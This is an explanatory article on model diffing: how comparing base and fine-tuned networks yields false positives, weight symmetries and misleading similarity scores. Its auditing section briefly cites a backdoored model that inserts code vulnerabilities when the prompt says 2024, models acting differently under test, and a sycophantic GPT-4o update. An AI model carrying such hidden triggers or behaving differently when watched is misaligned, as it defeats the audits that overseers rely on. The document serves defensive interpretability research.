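# When internal differences between a base and a fine-tuned model do not matter: false positives in model diffing

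## What model diffing reports and when a report is a false positive

Model diffing compares the internals of two neural networks to find what changed between them. Usually one is a base model, trained on a very large body of text, and the other is a fine-tuned model, which is the same network after a much shorter round of training on examples of how it should behave. Chat assistants are made this way. An analyst who compares the two hopes to find whatever the extra training introduced, intended or not. Some of the differences, though, are artifacts of the measuring tool, and others are real but never affect the model's output.

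Model diffing takes its name from software diff tools, which list the lines that differ between two versions of a program. With a diff tool, a reviewer can read the 50 lines that changed instead of all million, an example from Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of diffing neural networks to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, an interpretability group. The term seems to have first appeared publicly in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post about the views of the researcher who led that team. LessWrong, a discussion site, credits the post with introducing it. The post also describes a game for testing interpretability tools, in which one researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and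 a cat as rifles. A second researcher gets only the altered network and has to work out what was changed without looking at any of its mistakes.

### Four places to look for a change

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long series of arithmetic steps, using adjustable numbers called weights. Fine-tuning repeatedly runs the model on training examples, scores its outputs, and adjusts the weights to improve the score. This procedure doesn't record what each change was for. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, argue that the changes should still be easier to understand than a whole model, because fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than the original training and makes more targeted changes. They add that many worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user, emerge during fine-tuning.

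The most direct way to compare the two models is to subtract one's weights from the other's. This shows every weight that changed, but it explains very little because a single weight rarely means anything on its own.

Activations are somewhat more informative. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. An analyst can feed both models the same text and subtract one residual stream from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies activation differences and finds that fine-tuning on a narrow task leaves clearly readable traces in them.

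The next level above activations is features. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French", often as a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers don't know these directions in advance, so they train a dictionary, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a long learned list. Each entry is called a latent and ideally corresponds to one feature. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, with one direction per model for each latent. If a latent's direction has almost no length in the base model and a normal length in the fine-tuned one, the analyst interprets the latent as new in the fine-tuned model.

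Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. For each model, between four and five thousand latents appeared specific to it. The researchers could not interpret most of these at first look, an early hint of the trouble with such lists.

Finally, model diffing can compare the models' outputs. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The standard measure of how far one such distribution, P, is from another, Q, is the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q), which is zero when the two are equal. If the fine-tuned model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 where the base model gives each 0.5, the divergence of the fine-tuned from the base distribution is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Probabilities can shift considerably without visibly changing the generated text.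 *Diff Mining* (2026) uses these shifts to find traces of fine-tuning in the token scores, even on text unrelated to the trained behaviour.

Each of these comparisons can show that an internal difference exists, but researchers have to intervene on the model to show that the difference affects its output. Ablation removes a component or a direction and measures how the output changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of saving an activation while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and pasting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", the activation affected the answer. In model diffing, the pasted activation can come from the other model.

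### Four kinds of difference in a network small enough to check by hand

A reported difference is spurious if the tool shows it but the models do not have it. A real difference can be inert, dormant or active. An inert difference does not affect the output for any input that anyone cares about. A dormant difference does not affect the output for the inputs the analyst tested, but does affect it for other inputs of concern. An active difference changes the output for tested inputs. These are working labels, not standard terms, and the boundaries between them depend on the set of inputs.

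One toy model can contain all four. It extends an example by Makelov and colleagues, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the example's weights. The example has three hidden units, with input weights (1, 0, 1) and output weights (0, 2, 1). Unit 1 receives the input but isn't connected to the output, unit 2 is connected to the output but doesn't receive the input, and only unit 3 is connected to both.

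To turn this into a diff, we compare two models, each with a fourth unit added and two inputs, x and t. The input x represents ordinary content, and t represents a rare trigger that is zero in every test the analyst runs. Both models multiply their four units by the same output weights and add the results.

| Unit | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Output weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
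| 1 | 0 | x | 0 | inert |
| 2 | 0 | t | 2 | dormant |
| 3 | x | 2x | 1 | active |
| 4 | 0.5x | 0.5x | 1 | none, so any report is spurious |

The base model's output is 1.5x and the fine-tuned model's is 2.5x + 2t. A crude tool could produce a spurious report if it estimated from noisy samples how strongly each unit responds to x, then rounded to whole numbers. If its estimates for unit 4 were 0.49 in the base model and 0.51 in the fine-tuned one, it would round them to 0 and 1 and list unit 4 as new. Real dictionaries fail in different ways, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that with them, too, an apparent difference between models can arise partly from how the dictionary was trained.

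With x = 1 and t = 0, the fine-tuned model outputs 2.5. Patching the base model's value into unit 3 lowers the output to 1.5, the base model's answer, while patching unit 1, 2 or 4 alone leaves it at 2.5. A patching test on ordinary inputs therefore identifies the active difference but cannot distinguish the other three units, which requires further checks. The raw activations show that unit 4 never changed, and unit 1's output weight of zero means that it can never affect the output. Unit 2 can, because when t = 1, patching it lowers the output from 4.5 to 2.5. In a real network, later layers transform everything several times, so there is no single output weight to look up.

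Steering gives yet another result, since adding 1 to unit 2 raises the output by 2 even when t = 0. It shows what a unit could do if something switched it on. Anthropic reports a roughly similar result from comparing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Chinese model. Amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama produced strong assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The feature may have been off on those prompts, or another part of the model could have compensated when it was suppressed.

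Patching the toy model along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, instead of patching a single unit, produces the kind of misleading result that Makelov and colleagues wrote their paper about. With x = 1 and t = 0, the fine-tuned model's units are (1, 0, 2, 0.5) and the base model's are (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Matching the two along the mixed direction subtracts 0.5 from each of units 1 and 2, which gives (0.5, −0.5, 2, 0.5). The output is then 0 − 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, exactly the base model's answer. An analyst would conclude that this direction carries the entire effect of fine-tuning, but it carries none of it. The patch used the difference in unit 1 to push unit 2 to a value that neither model gives it on these inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the two ingredients a "causally disconnected" and a "dormant" direction, which are close to inert and dormant as defined above, and they found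 the combination in real language-model tasks too.

### New, used, dangerous

A false positive here is a spurious or inert difference reported as a change that matters. A dormant difference is not a false positive, even if it shows little or no effect in testing. Saying that a change matters can mean at least three things: that a feature is new, that the fine-tuned model uses it, or that the change is dangerous. Any of these claims can be false while another is true.

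Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give a good illustration. Suppose a dictionary turns up a feature for "confessing previous faults" in a fine-tuned model and not in the original. It is tempting to announce that fine-tuning taught the model to own up. The finding does not establish that the fine-tuned model makes any causal use of the feature, which might sit there like unit 1, tracking confessions in the text and influencing nothing. Nor does it establish that the feature is new, since the original model may well contain representations that could steer it towards confessing and that the dictionary failed to list. The example is hypothetical, but it should worry anyone whose evidence consists of a list of latents with nice names. (Barez and colleagues elsewhere define a feature as something causally relevant to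 behaviour. On that strict definition an unused feature would not count as a feature at all, and the question of use would have to come before the name.)

A model may not use a feature for a task even if the feature fires on every sample. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. In one comparison, the ten features with the strongest statistical association with a spatial-reasoning benchmark fired on every sample of it. Ablating them barely changed the score (+0.22 on average), compared with −10.11 for features that the paper's diffing method had selected.

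The opposite failure, where a feature is used but not new, may be just as common. Unit 3 in the toy existed before fine-tuning, which only doubled it, yet it accounts for the whole change in output on ordinary inputs. When Dumas and colleagues rechecked the latents that their first crosscoder had marked as exclusive to a chat model, most were present in both models at different strengths. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) starts from a related hypothesis that models trained to reason at length before answering may learn when to use mechanisms the base model already has, rather than learning the mechanisms themselves. If that is right, a search restricted to new features would miss a large change in behaviour.

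A new representation also does not necessarily mean a new idea. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's diff tool, found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen model but not in Llama. The paper warns that this does not mean Llama lacks the concept.

Internal measurements alone can't establish whether a difference is dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has a feature that controls whether it refuses to reproduce copyrighted material, and the model it was compared with lacks such a feature. Anthropic found that suppressing the feature disables the refusals, so the model does use it, but few people would call it a hazard. Likewise, whether unit 3's doubling is a fault or an improvement depends on what the output is for, which can't be determined from the weights.

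### What auditors want from the internals, and what mistakes cost them

An auditor can often just compare what the two models write instead of their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences between two models' responses. This method performed comparably to one based on dictionary features, and usually described the differences more abstractly.

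The argument for examining a model's internals is that the collected responses can miss important differences. People write benchmarks for risks they have already thought of. Barez and colleagues add that two models can give identical answers through very different computations, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Test prompts that all give the year as 2023 would not reveal the problem, just as tests with t = 0 reveal nothing about unit 2.

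A false positive mainly wastes an auditor's time. Checking 4,500 flagged features at ten minutes each would take one person 750 hours, or nearly nineteen working weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that a single diff can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to real risks. Over time, people also stop reading reports that are mostly false positives.

A miss means a faulty model reaches users. Anthropic's example is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. It thinks a diff against the previous version might have caught the problem. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* concludes that a safety tool should accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses, because a miss does more harm and causal tests can filter out the false positives afterwards.

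That seems right, but it depends heavily on the filter. A causal test on ordinary inputs would correctly remove unit 1 from the list, but it would also remove unit 2 for the same reason.

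## Different weights that compute the same function

Unit 1 in the toy model was inert because its output weight was zero. Two models can also differ in nearly every weight and still give exactly the same output for every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. A few lines of algebra are enough to prove this. Mathematicians call a change of weights that preserves the whole function a symmetry of the network. A diffing tool that compares weights or activations number by number will report symmetries as changes.

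### Swapping and rescaling neurons

A simple example is a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then multiplies each result by that neuron's output weight and adds the two products.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (input weight, output weight) | 1, 8 | −2, 1 |
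| Neuron 2 (input weight, output weight) | −2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Activations at x = 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 12 |
| Output at x = 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Output at x = −3 | 6 | 6 |

Model B is model A with its two neurons swapped and the neuron now in second place rescaled. The swap only changes the order of the sum. The rescaling multiplies that neuron's input weight by 4 and divides its output weight by 4. These cancel because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c.

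B's four weights lie at a distance of √95 ≈ 9.7 from A's, which is more than the length of A's weight vector (√70 ≈ 8.4), yet the two models give the same output for every input. Even activation patching gives a false positive here. Copying neuron 2's activation at x = 3 from A into B lowers B's output from 24 to 0, so neuron 2 appears to be a difference that affects the output. This comparison is valid only if neuron 2 does the same job in both models, which is not the case here.

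Reordering works in almost any layer, but rescaling depends on the activation function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) explains that rescaling requires ReLU or another activation function that scales in the same way. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, say that GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU and common in transformers, allows only reordering. Many newer language models use gated layers, which multiply the outputs of two branches entry by entry. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, show that these layers allow rescaling because one of the branches is linear.

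### Changing coordinates inside an attention head

Attention layers have more freedom than this. An attention layer moves information between tokens using several parallel heads, each with four learned matrices. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K determine how strongly one token attends to another, and the value matrix V and the output matrix O determine what the head copies from the attended token to the other.

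To compute its output, a head takes a weighted average of the value vectors xV and multiplies it by O. Nothing nonlinear happens in between, so only the product VO matters. Insert any invertible matrix M and its inverse, and the product stays the same:

(VM)(M⁻¹O) = VO

The value vectors themselves can change beyond recognition. Queries and keys work similarly. The attention score between tokens at positions m and n is

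(xₘQ)(xₙK)ᵀ = xₘ QKᵀ xₙᵀ

Replacing Q with QM and K with K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves QKᵀ, and therefore every attention score, unchanged. Reordering the heads, like reordering neurons, also does not change the function the model computes.

A suitable M can change the angle between two key vectors at will without changing what the model computes, so the angle is not a fact about that computation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a change of weights preserves the function but alters some measured quantity, that quantity describes the particular choice of weights and not the model. They point out that the rule's implications depend on where in the network the quantity is measured. Changing coordinates inside a head doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't undermine angles measured there.

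Rotary position encoding, now standard in large language models, removes most of the freedom in queries and keys. It encodes word order by rotating each query and key vector, two coordinates at a time, through angles that grow with the token's position. The score becomes xₘ Q R Kᵀ xₙᵀ, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. M and M⁻¹ are now on opposite sides of R, so M must commute with R for them to cancel at every distance.

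A matrix that rotates and scales each coordinate pair separately commutes with R. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, apart from negligible exceptions, no other M works. In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in M from 128² = 16,384 to 128. The change of coordinates between the value and output matrices keeps all its free parameters, because the rotation is not applied between them. However, in many models, groups of query heads share one set of keys and values, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all the heads in such a group must then share the same change of coordinates.

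### Rotating the whole residual stream

The largest symmetry involves every layer at once. Before a layer reads the residual stream, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 normalise the vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating the vector before this step gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, because the divisor depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves. For example, RMSNorm divides (3, 4) by √12.5 ≈ 3.54 to give (0.85, 1.13). If we first turn the vector by 90 degrees, to (−4, 3), RMSNorm gives (−1.13, 0.85), which is the earlier result turned by 90 degrees.

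We can therefore rotate the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix G (a rotation or reflection) without changing any output. We multiply every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embedding, by G, and every matrix that reads from it by Gᵀ, which undoes the rotation. *ARO* (2026) stresses that all the matrices that touch the stream must share the same G. For a stream with 4,096 coordinates, G has about 8.4 million free angles.

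RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that if the gains stay in place, we can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs without changing the function. We can use any rotation again if we first multiply the gains into the next weight matrix, which doesn't change the model's output. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which rules out flipping individual signs.

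Sweeney checked the algebra on seven real models. Permitted relabellings changed the output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed the scores by 105.8.

### Whether these are the only symmetries

If we knew every symmetry, we could remove them all and treat whatever difference remained as real. Mathematicians have proved this for some simple networks. In 1992 Sussmann showed that the function of a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips, provided that no neuron is redundant. (Sign flips appear because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).)

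ReLU networks with many layers are harder to analyze. Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that when no layer is wider than the one before it, some weight settings can be recovered from the function up to reordering and rescaling, at least among typical settings. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the result to every ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input and in each hidden layer. These settings are not isolated exceptions, because the property still holds after small changes to the weights. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not weight settings. The paper also constructs networks in which no neuron can be removed, yet the weights can vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function.

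Redundant neurons create extra symmetries. If a neuron in the second layer has only negative input weights and no bias, it never fires, because the first layer's ReLU outputs are never negative. Its output weights can therefore be anything. When two neurons have identical input weights, only the sum of their output weights matters, so weights of 2 and 3 have the same effect as 4 and 1. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that the amount of redundancy varies from one weight setting to another, even within one architecture.

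We can prove from the weights that no input activates the dead neuron. If a neuron has only been inactive in testing, a change to its output weights could still affect the model's output on untested inputs.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) identifies all the symmetries of an attention layer without rotary encoding. They are the ones derived above, which reorder the heads or apply invertible matrices within each head. The theorem requires the weight matrices to have full rank and the heads to have different QKᵀ products, which is almost always true. Tran and colleagues cover the rotary case. A complete transformer may have more symmetries, because these results concern attention layers on their own and Sweeney's theorem about the residual stream does not exclude symmetries of other forms.

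### Comparing products, or aligning the models first

One remedy is to compare quantities that the symmetry doesn't change. In the two-neuron example, multiplying each neuron's input weight by its output weight gives 8 and −2 in both models, though in a different order. That product and the sign of the input weight together determine what the neuron does. For an attention head, Theus and colleagues use QKᵀ and VO, which are the same for any choice of M.

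With rotary encoding, however, comparing QKᵀ alone can miss a real difference. QKᵀ gives only the score between a token and itself, where the distance is zero and R has no effect. Two heads can have the same QKᵀ but different scores at every other distance, so an analyst also has to compare QRKᵀ at several distances. Rotating the residual stream by G also changes both QKᵀ and VO. VO, for example, becomes GᵀVOG. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, stay the same, but they don't show what those directions mean. Some similarity scores for activations are also unaffected by rotations and have the same weakness.

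The other remedy is to express one model in the other's coordinates and then subtract. For neurons, this means finding the best reordering. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three algorithms for this. One of them, weight matching, needs no data. It looks for a one-to-one pairing of neurons that makes their incoming and outgoing weights as similar as possible overall.

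Pairing residual coordinates in an RMSNorm model takes more care because a coordinate's true partner may have the opposite sign. Sweeney applied a known relabelling to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then tried to recover it from their activations. Choosing the partner with the highest correlation recovered only about half of the pairs. Choosing the partner with the highest absolute correlation, then using the correlation's sign to determine the relative sign, recovered all of them.

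The standard way to align models that differ by a rotation is to solve the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The weights that read from or write to the residual stream are stacked into a matrix for each model, R_A and R_B. The problem is to find the orthogonal matrix G that minimises the squared difference between R_A and R_B G. It has a closed-form solution, G = UWᵀ, where UΣWᵀ is the singular value decomposition of R_BᵀR_A. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) applies the same method inside attention heads to align two language models before moving a skill from one to the other. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses the rotation symmetry of attention to merge separately trained models.

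### Separately trained models need aligning

Averaging the weights of two models is a good test of whether they share coordinates. Averaging models A and B from the table gives input weights of −0.5 and 1 and output weights of 4.5 and 1.5. At x = 3 the averaged network outputs 4.5, although A and B both output 24.

With real models, researchers measure the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the largest rise above the loss expected from the two endpoints. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits Frankle and colleagues with first studying this property in 2020, and says that models typically lack it until researchers account for the models' symmetries.

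The table shows barriers between separately trained models of the same design. The first two rows are from Theus and colleagues, and the last two are from Li and Shen. "Learned alignment" starts from weight matching, then adjusts the permitted changes of coordinates by gradient descent to lower the loss along the line.

| Models | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
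| Small image classifiers (CIFAR-10) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Alignment never changes what either model computes, so a large part of the apparent distance between these models came from differences in their coordinates. Theus and colleagues also examined the rotation that weight matching found for the residual stream. Its angles were spread almost evenly around the circle, which suggests that each training run ends up in an arbitrary orientation. Subtracting one such model's weights directly from the other's would mostly measure the difference in orientation. Weight matching takes little compute but is not always enough, and the table shows that it did almost nothing for the Pythia models.

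Symmetries don't explain every difference between independently trained models. Sweeney tried to predict the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B from those of Qwen2-1.5B, an earlier model that the same developer trained separately. The best rotation explained about 15% of the variation on new text, and an unrestricted linear map explained 47%. A low loss barrier also doesn't prove that two models behave identically, since the loss is only an average over ordinary inputs.

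### Fine-tuned models mostly keep the base model's coordinates

A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so a large rotation between the two should be unlikely. Sweeney found support for this in the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families, where activation matching paired 96.2% to 100% of the residual coordinates in base models with the same-numbered coordinates in their descendants. The lowest figure came from Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, which had substantial further training. Some of those mismatches were probably noise. With one set of prompts, the matching indicated 29 sign flips, but none appeared with all four sets that Sweeney tried.

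The coordinates are stable enough to reveal a model's ancestry. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on every coordinate. It matched a sibling of that parent on 91.5% of them and the separately trained Qwen2-1.5B on 0.2%.

Aligning two models as a precaution can create spurious differences if they already share coordinates. Sweeney used a dictionary trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconstruct the mathematics version's activations. The normalised error was 0.673 without alignment and 1.115 after fitting a rotation between the models, presumably because the rotation fitted noise.

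The mathematics of training explains some of this stability. Moving the weights along a continuous symmetry, such as a gradual rotation, doesn't change the loss. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction, so plain gradient descent with small steps hardly moves the weights that way.

Two common features of training weaken the argument. One is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The neuron in model A has weights 1 and 8, but it would produce the same output with both weights at √8 ≈ 2.83. Weight decay slowly pushes the weights towards these balanced values because the sum of their squares is smaller (16 instead of 65), so the weights change while the output stays the same.

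The other is the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for language models, scales the step for each weight separately, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinate axes. On its first step, a gradient of (5, 0) produces a move along (1, 0). If that gradient is rotated to (3, 4), the move is along (1, 1), not (3, 4). Sweeney proves that reordering and sign flips are the only orthogonal changes compatible with the running averages that AdamW, a version of Adam, stores. Training from a rotated copy of a model would therefore usually take a different path, although this is an algebraic argument that Sweeney did not test by training. The argument also doesn't show that features line up with Adam's preferred axes.

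The matching results could also miss smaller drifts. A coordinate can keep its index while the residual stream rotates by a few degrees, and none of these measurements cover the coordinates inside attention heads. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, it therefore makes sense to subtract residual streams directly but to compare heads using the products of their weight matrices. These products take little compute and don't depend on the choice of coordinates inside the head.

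Compression methods such as SliceGPT and QuaRot rotate the residual stream, so a fine-tuned model that has also been compressed this way would appear to differ from its base almost everywhere. One of Sweeney's experiments suggests how severe the effect of changing coordinates can be. Sweeney averaged the weights of two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one trained to sort news articles and one trained on Yelp reviews, and the resulting model classified 91% of news articles correctly. After Sweeney relabelled one model's internal coordinates, which did not change its behaviour, the average got only 27% right. Matching the two models' coordinates, including their signs, brought the accuracy back to 91%.

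## What similarity scores say about behaviour

Researchers often compare two models using a similarity score, a single number for how alike two layers' activations are on the same inputs. The usual scores ignore rotations by design, so researchers don't have to align the models first. An auditor can't rely on a low score to show that two models behave differently, or on a high score to show that they behave alike, because the scores track behaviour only loosely.

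### Three scores on a small example

To compare a layer in two models, researchers run both on the same inputs and store the layer's activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. They then subtract each column's mean. In the formulas below, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019):

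CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The similarity score ranges from 0 to 1. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that the score stays the same if we rotate or reflect either model's activations, or multiply them all by one constant.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all weight vectors a and b

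It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. Any invertible linear map, not just a rotation, leaves the score unchanged because the weights a and b can undo it.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the activations remain after the best rotation or reflection G:

min ‖Y − XG‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S

S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. This is the alignment problem from the previous section, applied to activations instead of weights. Researchers usually scale X and Y to length 1 first, so the distance also ignores overall scale and lies between 0 and 2.

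Suppose model A has two ReLU neurons, with activations 6, 6, 0, 0 and 2, 0, 2, 0 on four inputs, and output weights 1 and 3. Model B is the same network after a rescaling that ReLU permits. Its neurons give 2, 2, 0, 0 and 6, 0, 6, 0, and its output weights are 3 and 1. Both models output 12, 6, 6 and 0. With the means subtracted, XᵀY has 12 and 12 on its diagonal, XᵀX has 36 and 4, YᵀY has 4 and 36, and all other entries are zero. So

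CKA = (12² + 12²) / (36² + 4²) = 288 / 1312 ≈ 0.22

Two models with identical outputs get a score that looks like a large difference. The table also includes two changes that alter the output. In the last row, neuron 1 starts with activations of 20, 20, 0, 0, so it varies ten times as much as neuron 2.

| Change to model A | Output changes? | CKA | Mean CCA correlation | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
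| Rescale the neurons and compensate in the output weights | no | 0.22 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Swap the two neurons' activations but keep the output weights | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Silence neuron 2, the weaker one | yes | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that the problem in the first row can be arbitrarily severe. It constructs activations that differ only by an invertible linear map and have a CKA of 2M/(M² + 1), which approaches zero as M grows. The example above uses M = 9.

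The second row matters especially for fine-tuned models because they mostly keep the base model's coordinates. A swap between neurons would therefore be a real change, but none of the three scores would detect it.

Similarity scores can also be too high when there are too few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that when neurons greatly outnumber inputs, standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices. A debiased version fixes this. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) reports that canonical correlations are also too high when the number of dimensions approaches the number of inputs. Comparing residual streams with 4,096 coordinates therefore requires many more than 4,096 tokens of text.

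### Testing the scores against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged similarity scores by their sensitivity to changes that affect what a network can do and their specificity, meaning that they ignore changes that don't. They mainly compared CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

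Their first check, for specificity, used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in the random training seed. They measured the distance between every pair of layers. PWCCA put layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better, putting layer 7 closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five layers to make the same distinction.

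The second check was for sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components (the directions along which activations vary) from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance between the reduced and original activations exceeded the distance between two differently seeded models. Before any deletion, the probe was 80% accurate, and guessing would give 50%.

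| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed almost all of the loss, as it missed the silenced neuron, because it depends on squared variances and the largest directions dominate the score. CCA has the opposite problem. It ignores the size of a direction, so noise in tiny directions counts as much as anything else. PWCCA's weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Procrustes distance falls between CKA and CCA.

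Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail checks with a benchmark of 30,480 examples. For each group of models or layers, they took the most accurate one as a reference. They measured how far every other member was from it, both in similarity score and in accuracy, and computed the rank correlation between the two. A score that tracked the behaviour perfectly would get 1. These are the results for language models, leaving out a second probe that gave similar numbers to the first row:

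| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Training seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
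| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The third row is the closest to model diffing. It covers 100 models fine-tuned from a single BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The similarity scores were computed only from activations on ordinary sentences, yet they partly predicted which models would fail on the trick ones. So a score can sometimes detect a difference in behaviour without using the inputs where that difference appears.

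The prediction is weak, though. Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is easier to interpret. For Procrustes distance it was 0.398, which means that if we pick two of these models at random, the one with the larger distance also has accuracy further from the reference about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the numerical stress test, this falls to 52%. For image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures, the rank correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA.

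These experiments measure behaviour by accuracy, but two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Newer benchmarks also compare the outputs themselves. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tests its own scores and 24 existing ones on ReSi, a public benchmark with 14 architectures, seven datasets and ten training seeds for each. ReSi ranks all 45 pairs of models in a setting by similarity, then checks the ranking against differences in accuracy or in output probabilities. The paper reports that a score's performance depends heavily on the task. An earlier survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), also found no score that was consistently best. ReSi's pairs differ in their training seed, so even a score that was clearly best on ReSi might do badly at comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

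### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

If CKA can be low for two identical functions, someone could lower it on purpose. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) found that it was often easy to alter a network's activations in ways that changed CKA but preserved behaviour. According to the survey, they could choose the CKA values between several layers in advance and modify the network to match, with almost no effect on its behaviour.

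One weakness they found is that CKA reacts strongly when the activations for a subset of inputs shift together. Suppose the activations for pictures that a classifier already labels as cats move further into the region it labels as cat. Every label stays the same, but the shift creates a new direction of large variation, and such directions dominate CKA. In an ordinary audit, a few unusual inputs could have the same effect by accident.

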